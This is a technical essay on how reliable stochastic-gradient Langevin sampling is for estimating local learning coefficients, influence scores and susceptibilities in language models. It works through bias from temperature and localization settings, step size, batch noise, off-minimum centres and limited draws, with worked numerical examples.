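# Reliability of Langevin-sampling estimates of local posterior quantities in large language models

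## What do these estimates measure, and how does Langevin sampling produce them?

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws random samples from a probability distribution over a neural network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced it in 2011 to make Bayesian statistics practical on large datasets. More recently, researchers have applied it to networks that are already trained. They start the sampler at the trained weights, let it move them at random, and record how the network's losses change. A loss is a penalty for a poor prediction. For a language model, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next in the text.

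Researchers use these records to estimate how tightly constrained the weights are and how much particular training examples affect particular behaviours. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the estimator that started this line of work. Three of its five authors (Zach Furman, George Wang and Daniel Murfet) and Jesse Hoogland have since written many of the papers that extend this work, so the people who test these methods are largely the people who designed them.

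Training ends at one setting of the weights, w*, which is partly arbitrary. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Other changes to the weights, even small ones, ruin the predictions. Measuring the loss only at w* cannot reveal which changes affect the predictions.

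The Fisher information matrix F is the standard summary of how a model's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. To second order, moving the weights a small step d from w* changes the predictions by ½ dᵀFd, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). In a regular model, F is positive in every direction and no two weight settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are singular. F is zero along some directions, and the change in predictions there depends on higher-order terms that F leaves out. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers such models, and most of the quantities below come from it.

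### The localized tempered posterior

A Bayesian posterior over a network's weights combines a prior (a distribution chosen before seeing any data) with the evidence. Let L_n(w) be the average loss over n training examples. Since each loss is minus a log probability, a network with weights w assigns the whole dataset the probability exp(−nL_n(w)), and the posterior is proportional to this probability times the prior.

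Two changes make this usable for a single trained network. Tempering multiplies the loss by a further factor β, the inverse temperature. As β appears only in the product nβ, people usually treat nβ as one setting. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describe it as adjusting the effective size of the dataset: β = 2 would amount to updating twice on every example. Localization replaces the prior with a Gaussian centred on w*. Without it the posterior would spread over every region of low loss, including solutions that training never came near. The resulting density is proportional to

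exp( −nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|² )

The first term gives higher probability to weights with low loss, and the second to weights close to the trained weights w*, with a strength set by the localization parameter γ. Along a direction where the loss is flat, only the second term has an effect, and the weights spread around w* with a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is 0.1 for γ = 100 and about 0.012 for γ = 7,000. Along a direction where the loss rises as (a/2)x² at distance x from w*, the standard deviation falls to 1/√(nβa + γ).

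Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that nβ and γ are both part of the definition of this distribution. Changing either one changes the distribution being sampled, so we should expect different estimates even from a perfect sampler.

### Drawing from it

Nobody can sample this distribution directly, since it has as many dimensions as the network has weights. SGLD approaches it in small steps, each of the form

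new w = w − (ε/2) · [ nβ · g(w) + γ(w − w*) ] + N(0, ε)

Here g(w) is the gradient of the average loss on a small random batch of m training examples, so subtracting it moves the weights towards lower loss. The term γ(w − w*) pulls the weights back towards their trained values. The final term adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance ε to each weight. The step size ε therefore sets the strength of both the pull and the noise. Without the pull and the noise, the update is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of εnβ/2.

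In a single step, the noise scales with √ε and the drift with ε, so the noise is usually much larger. Over many steps, however, the noise largely cancels because its direction is random each time, while the drift accumulates. The balance between them keeps the weights moving through the target distribution, whereas plain gradient descent would move them toward a minimum of the loss. The samples match the target distribution exactly only with exact gradients and vanishingly small steps, which is one of several sources of error. SGLD is attractive because each step takes about as much computation as a training step, while older samplers need a gradient over the whole training set at every step.

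One run of the sampler is called a chain, and each weight setting kept from it is called a draw. Because a chain starts at w*, where the loss is unusually low, its early steps are unrepresentative. Users plot the loss against the step number (the loss trace) and discard the steps before the plot flattens, which are called burn-in. They often run several chains from the same starting point and pool the draws. They also choose which weights the sampler may change.

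Published choices differ widely. The table lists three, from a test on deep linear networks (products of weight matrices with no nonlinearity), a study of a small language model, and an analysis of Pythia-2.8B, an openly available language model with 2.8 billion weights.

| Choice | Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks of about 100 million weights | Hoogland and colleagues, language model of about 3 million weights | Kreer and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B |
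|---|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| nβ | about 72,000 | 21.7 | 2,000 |
| Localization γ | 1 | 100 | 7,000 |
| Batch size m | 500 | 100 | 64 |
| Chains | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Draws kept per chain | 5,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Burn-in steps | 45,000 | none listed | 100 |
| Weights that move | all | all | attention weights only |

The values of nβ differ because the papers choose it in different ways. Lau and colleagues followed Watanabe's theory and set β = 1/log n, which gives the 72,000 for a million examples. Hoogland and colleagues found that such a large multiplier forces the step size down until the gradient term is much larger than the noise, so they replaced n with the batch size, which gives 100/log 100 = 21.7 for a batch of 100. Kreer and colleagues tuned nβ as a free setting. They also reported better results over a wider range of settings from preconditioned samplers,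 which give each weight its own step size based on the recent size of its gradients.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) puts a number on how constrained the weights are. Fix a small tolerance δ, and consider all the weight settings near w* whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than δ. Call the volume of that region V(δ). As δ goes to zero the volume shrinks roughly as a power of δ,

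V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC. (In some cases a power of log δ multiplies the right-hand side, without affecting λ.) Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is also the number of extra bits it takes to specify weights that are twice as close to the minimum in loss. A low LLC means a lot of room near w*. Strictly, the definition uses the population loss, meaning the average over the distribution that the data come from, and requires w* to be a local minimum of it.

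Suppose a toy network has two weights, u and v, and its excess loss is (u+v)². The region where (u+v)² < δ is a strip, because u+v must lie between −√δ and √δ while u−v is free. The strip's width is proportional to δ^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the excess loss is u⁴, u must lie within δ^(1/4) of zero while v is free, so the LLC is 1/4. If the excess loss is u² + v², the LLC is 1.

According to Hoogland and colleagues, when the excess loss is a sum of separate terms, each quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to the LLC, each quartic direction 1/4 and each unused direction nothing. A regular model with d weights therefore has an LLC of d/2. The size of the curvature doesn't affect the LLC, so 100u² and u² have the same value. This is a reason to be wary of the common description of the LLC as a measure of how "broad" a minimum is. For an excess loss of u⁴, the Fisher information at the origin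 is zero, as it would be if u had no effect. The LLC is 1/4 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it distinguishes two cases that look identical to a second-order measure.

Measuring volumes in a billion dimensions is hopeless, but the posterior offers a way round. If V(δ) grows as δ^λ, the amount of volume with an excess loss close to x is proportional to x^(λ−1). The tempered posterior weights that volume by exp(−nβx). The average of x under the product of the two is λ/(nβ), a standard result for the gamma distribution. Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore recovers λ, and that is the estimator:

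estimated λ = nβ · ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) )

where E stands for the posterior average and, in practice, for the mean over draws. With nβ = 100, a loss of 2.00 at w* and a mean loss of 2.05 over the draws, the estimate is 5. To save computation, Lau and colleagues reuse the batch losses that the sampler has already calculated on its way to each gradient, in place of a fresh pass over all the data.

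This quick derivation ignores the spring. Lau and colleagues give a fuller one using the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the total posterior mass near w*. It grows with the dataset as nL_n(w*) + λ log n plus smaller terms, and at β = 1/log n the posterior average of nL_n(w) has the same two leading terms. They prove this when λ is the coefficient of the Gaussian-localized problem. They conjecture that this coefficient equals the true LLC for a suitable γ, and their experiments support the conjecture.

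A whole-network estimate is of limited use for understanding what one part of a model does. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) restricts the measurement to a single component, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text). The method freezes all the other weights at their trained values, measures volume only over the component's weights, and projects each SGLD step onto them. It can also replace the training data with data of one kind, in both the gradients and the losses.

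In their two-layer transformer, two heads that continue repeated sequences had nearly equal restricted LLCs on the general training text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. The researchers also disabled each head in turn. The predictions that worsened most without the higher-valued head were more syntactic than those that worsened most without the other, which is consistent with its higher value on code.

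### Influence as a covariance

We can also use the same draws to estimate how the posterior average of an observable φ would change if one training example counted for slightly more. An observable is any number computed from the weights, such as the loss on a test set. Retraining a large model with the example reweighted would take far too much compute to repeat for thousands of examples.

The posterior allows a shortcut. Write ℓ_i(w) for the loss on example i. Raising that example's weight by a small amount h multiplies the density at w by exp(−βhℓ_i(w)), which is about 1 − βhℓ_i(w). Probabilities must still add up to one, and rescaling them changes the factor to about

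1 − βh · ( ℓ_i(w) − E[ℓ_i] )

Weight settings lose probability where the example's loss is above average and gain it where the loss is below average. Averaging φ times this factor over the old posterior gives the new average of φ. The change is −βh times the average of φ(w) · (ℓ_i(w) − E[ℓ_i]), which is by definition the covariance of φ and ℓ_i. So the derivative of E[φ] with respect to the example's weight is −β · Cov(φ, ℓ_i). The covariance is taken over the original posterior, so no retraining is needed. Physicists have long used the same relation to predict a material's response to an external field from its spontaneous fluctuations.

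Kreer and colleagues call the quantity −Cov(ℓ_i, φ) the Bayesian influence of example i on φ, leaving out the factor β. It takes little arithmetic. Suppose four draws give these values:

| Draw | Loss on the example | Observable | Product of deviations from the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | (−0.1)(−0.2) = 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | (0.1)(0.2) = 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | (−0.2)(−0.3) = 0.06 |
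| 4 | 1.3 | 2.5 | (0.2)(0.3) = 0.06 |

The mean loss is 1.1 and the mean observable is 2.2. The products of the deviations from these means add up to 0.16, and dividing by four gives a covariance of 0.04 and an influence score of −0.04. (Software often divides by one less than the number of draws, here three, but the difference matters only when there are few draws.) With β = 1, raising the example's weight by a tenth should lower the average observable by 0.004, from 2.2 to 2.196. Reweighting the four draws by exp(−0.1 × loss) and averaging again gives the same answer.

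The score is negative if giving the example more weight lowers the observable, and positive if it raises the observable. When the observable is the loss on a test question, examples with negative scores help the model with that question and examples with positive scores hurt it. The signs are easy to confuse because helpful examples have negative scores but positive covariances.

The classical influence function is an older statistical tool for the same job. It estimates where the minimum of the loss would move if the example counted for more, and its formula contains the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In a singular model that inverse does not exist, so practitioners add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal. Kreer and colleagues show that if the localized posterior were a Gaussian around w*, the leading term of the Bayesian score would be this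 modified formula, with γ as the added constant. The remaining terms involve higher derivatives, which the classical formula omits. Real networks do not satisfy the Gaussian assumption, so the result explains why the two methods often agree but does not guarantee that they will.

A susceptibility measures how the posterior average of φ responds to a shift in the whole training distribution. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) mix a small fraction h of another distribution, such as extra legal text, into the training data. They define the susceptibility as the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes with h, divided by nβ. By the same argument, it equals −Cov(φ, L′ − L), where L′ is the average loss on the added data and L is the average loss on the original data. For a single added example, this becomes −Cov(φ, ℓ_i − L), and the susceptibility for a larger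 set of added data is the average of these values over its examples.

The susceptibility then differs from the influence score only in subtracting the average training loss, L, from the example's loss. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) traces this to the experiment each number describes. The influence score describes giving one example more weight and leaving the others alone, whereas the susceptibility describes taking that weight from all the examples so that the total stays fixed. Continuing the calculation above, suppose the average training loss at the four draws was 1.00, 1.10, 1.00 and 1.10. Its covariance with the observable is 0.0125, so the susceptibility is −(0.04 − 0.0125) = −0.0275. Part of the example's apparent influence came from a rise and fall in loss that all the examples shared.

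Papers on susceptibilities also tend to use different observables. Baker and colleagues use the excess training loss when only one attention head's weights vary. After subtracting the head's average, they interpret a negative susceptibility for a token as a sign that the head helps predict that token, and a positive one as a sign that the head works against it. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the same per-component definition to language models, again with the localized posterior.

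*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) defines the loss kernel as the covariance between the losses on any two inputs, with no minus sign. It does not measure the effect of training data on behaviour, so neither input has to be in the training set. The kernel is symmetric, and a large value means that the same changes to the weights raise the loss on both inputs. Adam and colleagues often divide it by the two standard deviations to get a correlation between −1 and 1, as Kreer and colleagues do with influence scores. This keeps inputs whose losses vary widely from dominating. In the four-draw example the correlation is 0.99.

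### What people want the numbers for

Researchers use LLC estimates mainly to track a model through training. Hoogland and colleagues computed them at many checkpoints of their small language model and used the plateaus in the curve to divide training into five stages. In the first stage, the model learned which token tends to follow which. In the second, it learned longer common phrases. In the third and fourth, it developed the attention heads that let it continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the same text. The researchers found no notable change in the fifth. The estimated LLC fell slightly during the third stage while the loss kept improving, so it does not always rise as the loss falls.

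The estimate rose by about 58 over the whole run. A regular model of that size would have an LLC of about 1.5 million, which is half its number of weights.

Influence scores and susceptibilities are used to trace behaviour back to data. In Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found the strongest correlations between tokens that mean the same thing, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". Baker and colleagues arranged susceptibilities in a matrix, with tokens as rows and the attention heads of a 3-million-parameter model as columns, and looked for its main directions of variation. In each of the four training runs they examined, one direction separated the heads that earlier work had identified as continuing repeated sequences from the others. An engineer might use such scores to find the examples behind an unwanted behaviour without first guessing what those examples look like.

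The most ambitious use of these estimates is to choose the training data. *Patterning* (2026), by Wang and Murfet, starts from a desired change in the observables and inverts the matrix of susceptibilities to find a reweighting of the data that should produce it. Wang, Donoway and Murfet have since tried this on a 9-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores a chatbot's answers) to make it rely less on their length and formatting.

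## Where can errors enter the estimate?

An SGLD estimate of the LLC can be wrong for three reasons. The posterior average it targets depends on nβ and γ, and may be far from the LLC. The chain may sample a different distribution from the one in the formula. Even a perfect chain produces a limited number of draws, so its averages are noisy. Reducing one of these errors often increases another.

### The target at finite temperature

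For a quadratic loss we can work out the target by hand. Suppose the excess loss near w* is ½(μ₁x₁² + μ₂x₂² + …), where x_i is the distance moved along direction i and μ_i is the curvature there. The localized posterior is then a Gaussian. Its exponent along direction i is −½(nβμ_i + γ)x_i², so x_i has variance 1/(nβμ_i + γ) and adds ½μ_i/(nβμ_i + γ) to the average excess loss. Multiplying by nβ and summing over directions gives

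estimated λ = ½ Σ nβμ_i / (nβμ_i + γ)

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), who had no part in designing the estimator, derive the same formula in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They note that it gives half of what David MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters in his 1992 work on Bayesian methods for neural networks.

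The true LLC is simpler: every direction with positive curvature contributes 1/2, however small the curvature. With three directions of curvature 1, 0.01 and 0, the LLC is exactly 1. The formula gives these contributions instead:

| Setting | μ = 1 | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nβ = 100, γ = 1 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.745 |
| nβ = 10,000, γ = 1 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.995 |
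| nβ = 100, γ = 100 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.255 |

Here, γ and nβ affect the estimate only through their ratio, γ/nβ. A direction contributes nearly 1/2 if its curvature is far above this ratio, 1/4 if its curvature equals the ratio, and an amount proportional to its curvature if it is far below. When most directions fall below the ratio, the estimate measures total curvature instead of counting constrained directions.

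The shortfall can be huge in a large network. A million directions of curvature 0.0001 add 500,000 to the true LLC, but at nβ = 100 and γ = 1 they add only about 4,950 to the estimate. The ratio of γ to nβ was about 0.000014 in the deep linear network runs by Lau and colleagues and about 4.6 in Hoogland and colleagues' language model. Curvatures in two different networks aren't directly comparable, but a ratio of 4.6 is a reason for caution in comparing that model's estimated rise of 58 with the 1.5 million of a regular model. Some of the difference may come from directions that affect the loss, but too weakly to add much to the estimate.

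A weakly curved direction can also be mistaken for a singular one. At nβ = 100 and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.250 to the estimate. A direction with excess loss u⁴, whose true contribution to the LLC is 1/4, contributes about 0.24. One estimate is therefore not enough to distinguish them, although this distinction is what separates the LLC from second-order measures. Raising nβ to 10,000 makes the difference visible, because the weakly curved direction's contribution rises to 0.495 while the singular direction's stays near 0.25.

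If the asymptotic theory held exactly, the posterior average of nL_n plotted against 1/β would be a straight line with slope λ. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reviews estimators that fit this line to averages taken at several temperatures. It also proposes fitting a parabola and taking its slope at a chosen temperature, to allow for a coefficient that varies with temperature when n is finite.

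A single run also provides some of this information. Ji and colleagues show that the estimate's rate of change with log nβ equals the estimate minus (nβ)² times the posterior variance of the loss. In the first row of the table, the estimate is 0.745 and the variance term is 0.615, so the estimate should be rising by about 0.13 per unit of log nβ and has not settled. This check requires computing the loss on the same data at every draw, because differences between batches would inflate the variance.

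Lau and colleagues prove that the true LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, including the rescaling of ReLU units, but the estimate has this property only partly. Suppose such a rescaling doubles the distance that the weights must move along the second direction to produce a given change in loss. The curvature μ falls from 0.01 to 0.0025, and the direction's contribution to the estimate at nβ = 100 and γ = 1 falls from 0.25 to 0.10, even though the network's predictions and LLC have not changed. This effect is negligible only where nβμ is much larger than γ.

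The definitions of influence scores and susceptibilities, by contrast, include nβ and γ, so there is no exact limit that the estimates should approach. The two settings still determine how much each direction contributes. To leading order, the posterior covariance of two losses is the sum over directions of g_i g′_i/(nβμ_i + γ), where g_i and g′_i are the slopes of the two losses at w* and μ_i is the curvature. If γ is much larger than every nβμ_i, this is just the dot product of two gradients divided by γ, which can be computed without sampling. If nβ is large, the flat directions dominate. With the settings that Kreer and colleagues used for Pythia-2.8B, the two terms in the denominator are equal at a curvature of 3.5.

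### Centres that are not minima

The LLC estimator subtracts the loss at w*, on the assumption that w* is a minimum. Suppose the minimum is really a distance b away, so that the loss along one direction is ½(x − b)² while the spring still pulls towards x = 0. The draws gather near b, where the loss is lower than at the starting point. Ji and colleagues work out the resulting estimate:

nβ/(2(nβ+γ)) − (nβ)²b²(nβ+2γ)/(2(nβ+γ)²)

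At nβ = 100 and γ = 1, this estimate is about 0.495 − 50b², where b is the centre's offset from the minimum. An offset of 0.2 gives −1.5, which is impossible for an LLC. An offset of 0.05 gives 0.37, which is plausible but still a quarter too low. A negative estimate therefore signals a problem, but a positive one does not show that the centre was a minimum.

When γ is small, the amount subtracted is roughly nβ times the difference between the network's current loss and the loss at the minimum. At nβ = 72,000, a difference of 0.001 lowers the estimate by 72. This matters for language models because developers usually stop training them while the loss is still falling.

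Lau and colleagues warn that a chain can also move from a genuine local minimum into a region of lower loss. To prevent this, they suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ. But smaller steps and shorter chains risk exploring too little, and a large γ can outweigh the gradient of the loss. In their experiments on an image classifier, they removed by hand the runs that diverged or gave negative estimates, and judged these too rare to change the curves.

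Another solution is to change the loss. Ji and colleagues replace the loss on the data with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so w* is guaranteed to be a minimum. But the estimate then measures how tightly the need to preserve the model's predictions constrains the weights, whether or not those predictions fit the data. Fitting a slope across temperatures also avoids the problem in this example, provided nβ is much larger than γ, because it doesn't use the loss at w*.

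### What the theorems guarantee

In 2013 Watanabe proved that an estimator of this kind is asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its average over possible datasets approaches the true value as n grows. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) restates the theorem for the LLC. The theorem requires β to be proportional to 1/log n and w* to be a local minimum of the population loss. It also requires the posterior to be confined to a bounded neighbourhood of w* in which no point has a lower loss and no point with equal loss has a lower LLC.

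The standard technical conditions also require an analytic loss (one that equals its own Taylor series near each point). This excludes ReLU networks, though Lau and colleagues note that many results still hold when such conditions are relaxed. Another condition, "relatively finite variance", requires all the best weight settings to give the same predictions, and limits how much the log-likelihood ratio can vary between examples compared with its average. It holds if some setting of the network reproduces the true data distribution exactly, as in synthetic tests. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data.

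The estimator used in practice also breaks, by design, the condition that the weights stay in a bounded region. It uses a Gaussian pull towards w*, which does not confine them to one, as Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two forms of localization are equivalent, but this is still unproven.

Even when every condition holds, convergence is slow. Dividing Lau and colleagues' expansion by log n gives

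estimated λ ≈ λ + U · √(λ/(2 log n))

plus a remainder that shrinks like 1/log n. Here U is a random number of mean zero that depends on which dataset we happen to have. If U is about 1, then for λ = 100 and a million examples the error is about 1.9. That is tolerable, but squaring the size of the dataset, from a million examples to a trillion, reduces it only by a factor of √2.

The remainder term is harder to judge. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that the corresponding term in Watanabe's free-energy expansion has no explicit bound at finite n, and develops a framework meant to supply such bounds. The online essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that in high-dimensional networks the errors at finite data may be very large, perhaps exponentially large in the number of parameters. It adds that the theory needs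 the singularity to be exact in the limit of infinite data.

The quadratic example supports at least part of this complaint. A direction of curvature 10⁻¹² adds 1/2 to the LLC, although no realistic dataset could distinguish it from a flat one. I think this is at least as much a problem with using the exact LLC as the standard of measure as it is with the estimates. A posterior average at stated values of nβ and γ can be a sensible measurement in its own right, but the theorems about the LLC don't apply to it.

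In *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) define susceptibilities using the population loss, which nobody can compute, so the estimator uses the loss on n examples instead. They prove that the difference between the covariances under the two losses goes to zero as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero. Choosing β = 1/log n meets both conditions as n grows. The proof assumes a bounded region of weights, an analytic loss, finite fourth moments for the loss and for the shift in the data, and a version of relatively finite variance for the observable. Under a stronger moment condition, the estimator is also asymptotically unbiased.

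The theorem shows that the absolute difference between the two covariances vanishes, but in its setting both covariances shrink towards zero anyway as the posterior tightens, so this does not guarantee a small percentage error. The lemmas behind the theorem are more informative, because they show that the leading terms of the individual averages match, with a correction of order √β. For β = 1/log n and a million examples, √β is 0.27, and the proof does not specify the constant that multiplies it. A smaller β reduces this correction, but at fixed n it also lowers nβ, which must be large for the theorem to apply.

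For observables tied to one component, such as those of Baker and colleagues, the theorem covers a rescaled susceptibility, which omits a factor that compares the posterior mass on that component's slice of weight space with the mass of the whole posterior. Researchers do not estimate this factor in practice, and it can differ between attention heads, so the raw sizes of two heads' susceptibilities may not be comparable.

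Elliott and Murfet also examine the inversion step in patterning. The obvious estimator applies a pseudo-inverse to the estimated matrix, which leaves zero singular values at zero and inverts the others. This estimator is not asymptotically unbiased in general. If a singular value is truly 0 but sampling error makes it 0.01, the pseudo-inverse gives 100 instead of 0. They recover both guarantees by replacing 1/σ with σ/(σ² + ρ) for a fixed positive ρ. With ρ = 0.01, the 100 drops to about 1, while a singular value of 1 still has an inverse of 0.99. The guarantees then apply to this damped solution, not to the original one.

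### What the chain samples

All these theorems assume exact draws from the posterior. Elliott and Murfet say explicitly that they leave the error of SGLD aside.

The quadratic loss is again a good place to see that error. Along one direction, let h = nβμ + γ, the total curvature of the loss and the spring together. With exact gradients, each SGLD step multiplies x by 1 − εh/2 and adds noise of variance ε. Once the variance v has stopped changing, it must satisfy v = (1 − εh/2)²v + ε, and solving for v gives

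v = 1 / ( h(1 − εh/4) )

The target variance is 1/h. At εh = 0.4, the chain's variance is 11% too large, and so is that direction's contribution to the LLC. At εh = 2, both are double what they should be. At εh = 4 or more, the multiplier 1 − εh/2 is −1 or below, and the chain does not converge to a stationary distribution. Running the chain longer does not remove the bias. Elliott and Murfet credit Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2016) with establishing that SGLD with a constant step size has a bias that does not vanish.

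With smaller steps, the starting point affects the chain for more steps. In a direction with curvature h, this effect is multiplied by 1 − εh/2 at each step, so the direction needs about 2/(εh) steps to settle. The steepest direction limits how large ε can be, and the flattest then determines how long the chain must run. The next table shows the same three directions, with ε set so that εh = 0.4 in the steepest.

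| Setting | Step size | Steps to settle, μ = 1 | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nβ = 100, γ = 1 | 0.004 | 5 | about 250 | about 500 |
| nβ = 10,000, γ = 1 | 0.00004 | 5 | about 500 | about 50,000 |
| nβ = 100, γ = 100 | 0.002 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Ranking the settings by how fast their chains settle reverses the earlier order. The setting that came closest to the true LLC has the slowest chain, and the one with the worst estimate settles almost at once. The slowest direction contributes nothing to the LLC, so it does not harm that estimate. It can matter a great deal for a covariance, because a direction that is flat for the average training loss may still change the loss on one example or on a test question.

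The same arithmetic applies to the largest deep linear networks of Lau and colleagues, where ε was 2 × 10⁻⁸, γ was 1 and the chain ran for 50,000 steps. A flat direction would need 100 million steps to settle. After 50,000 steps, the noise has moved a free weight by only about 0.03, while the posterior formula gives a spread of 1. The draws stayed close to w* because the run was short, much more than because of γ. The LLC estimates could still be accurate, but the draws did not come from the full posterior in the formula. Hitchcock and Hoogland say that a central issue in explaining why these samplers work is what determines the chains' "effective support", and by this calculation the number of steps helps determine it.

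A chain that is too short gives an LLC estimate that is too low, because curved directions in which the chain has not settled contribute too little. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss trace is flat, since even a slow upward slope can mean a significant underestimate.

A preconditioned sampler sets a separate step size for each weight, which can help with a mix of steep and flat directions only when those directions line up with individual weights. If the excess loss is (u+v)², the gradients for u and v are always equal, so both weights get the same step size. The sampler then still uses the same step size along the steep direction, in which u and v rise together, and the flat direction, in which one rises as the other falls. Hitchcock and Hoogland nevertheless found that preconditioning helped in their benchmark.

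Estimating gradients from small batches adds unintended noise. If one example's gradient along a direction has variance s², the average over m independently chosen examples has variance s²/m. The update multiplies the gradient by εnβ/2, so batch noise adds ε²(nβ)²s²/(4m) to the intended noise variance of ε. For a log-probability loss, s² equals the curvature μ when the model matches the data distribution. In a steep direction, the ratio of unintended to intended noise variance is then about εh · nβ/(4m).

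With εh = 0.4, nβ = 10,000 and batches of 100, that ratio is 10, and the chain spreads far too widely. With Hoogland and colleagues' nβ of 21.7, it is about 0.02. Their choice of nβ = m/log m therefore keeps batch noise small but makes the posterior much less sharply focused. Lau and colleagues' deep linear networks have no batch noise at w*, because their labels are noiseless and every example's gradient is zero there, but this isn't true of models trained on real text.

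### Losses that rise faster than a parabola

With exact gradients, SGLD becomes the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which omits the accept-or-reject test that other samplers use to correct numerical errors. Hitchcock and Hoogland collect results on where this algorithm fails. Roberts and Tweedie showed in 1996 that it does not converge to its target for a class of polynomial log-densities with degenerate critical points. Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden showed in 2011 that it diverges if the gradient of the log-density grows any faster than linearly with distance, which is the rate on a quadratic.

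An excess loss of u⁴ shows how the sampler can diverge. Without the noise and the spring, each step multiplies u by 1 − 2εnβu². With ε = 0.001 and nβ = 100, u shrinks towards zero if it starts with |u| below about 3.2. From u = 4, the next values are −8.8, 127 and about −414,000, because each step heads towards zero but overshoots it and lands farther away on the other side.

Most positive results about SGLD assume that the gradient of the loss changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, or limit its growth in some other way. Both kinds of assumption fail for deep linear networks with more than one layer. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of such a network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with just two layers the gradient can grow like the cube of the distance from the origin. For neural networks in general, they argue only that the assumptions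 are unlikely to hold.

I don't think these theorems show that short local runs are useless. In the u⁴ example, the posterior is only about 0.3 wide, and a chain that starts at zero has practically no chance of reaching 3.2 in any run of practical length. The divergence results concern the whole space, while the estimates rely on a short run from one point. However, no theorem covers these short runs. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem, and the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

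Lau and colleagues suggest checking the step size by computing the probability that an adjusted Langevin sampler would have accepted each step, without rejecting any. They tune the step size until the average probability is between 0.90 and 0.95. Measuring it at one step in twenty is enough. A low average means the steps are too large for the steep directions. Very small steps give a high average even when the flat directions are far from settled, so this check can't replace a long loss trace.

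### Too few independent draws

Even when the chain has settled and its bias is negligible, its averages vary from run to run. For the LLC this variation is often modest. Under the volume law, nβ times the excess loss follows a gamma distribution whose mean and variance are both λ, so the average of N independent draws has a standard error of √(λ/N). With λ = 100 and 100 draws, the standard error is 1, or one percent of λ.

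The baseline loss can be a larger source of noise. In their deep linear network experiments, Hitchcock and Hoogland subtract the loss on the first batch, whereas Lau and colleagues subtract the loss on the whole dataset. If a language model's losses varied between examples with a standard deviation of 0.5, a baseline computed from a first batch of 100 would typically be off by 0.05. Multiplying by nβ = 100 would turn this into an error of 5 in the estimate, which a longer chain would not reduce.

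Successive draws from a chain are correlated because each starts where the last one ended. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same standard error. If the correlation between neighbouring draws is a, and correlation decays geometrically with the number of steps between draws, as it does on a quadratic, N draws have an effective sample size of N(1 − a)/(1 + a). Here a = 1 − εh/2. At the settings of Hoogland and colleagues (ε = 0.001 and γ = 100), a is 0.95 for a flat direction, where h = γ. If a chain keeps every step, its 200 draws have an effective sample size of about 5 for that direction, and 20 chains together give about 100.

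The effective sample size depends on the quantity being measured. The total loss may fluctuate quickly while an observable that depends on flatter directions drifts slowly, so an effective sample size computed from the loss does not apply to an influence score.

Running several chains allows another check, R-hat, which compares the variation between the chains' means with the variation within each chain. For long chains, R-hat is approximately the square root of (W + B)/W, where W is the average variance within a chain and B is the variance of the chain means. For example, four chains with means of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, each with a within-chain variance of 0.04, have a B of 0.0167 and an R-hat of 1.19. Statisticians generally want R-hat to be close to 1, and a common upper limit is 1.01.

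An R-hat near 1 is weaker evidence of convergence here than in ordinary Bayesian work, because these chains all start at w*, whereas people usually try to start them far apart. If the loss is still climbing at the same rate in every chain, the chain means agree and R-hat stays near 1. Splitting each chain in half and treating the halves as separate chains reveals the trend. Even then, R-hat can't detect errors that all the chains share, such as the step-size bias or a centre that isn't a minimum.

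The same limit applies to error bars computed from separate chains. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) gives each chain its own noise, its own data for the sampler and its own data for evaluating the losses, then reports the standard error over chains, which captures random variation from all three sources. The error bar is imprecise when there are only a few chains, with a relative error of about 40% for four chains.

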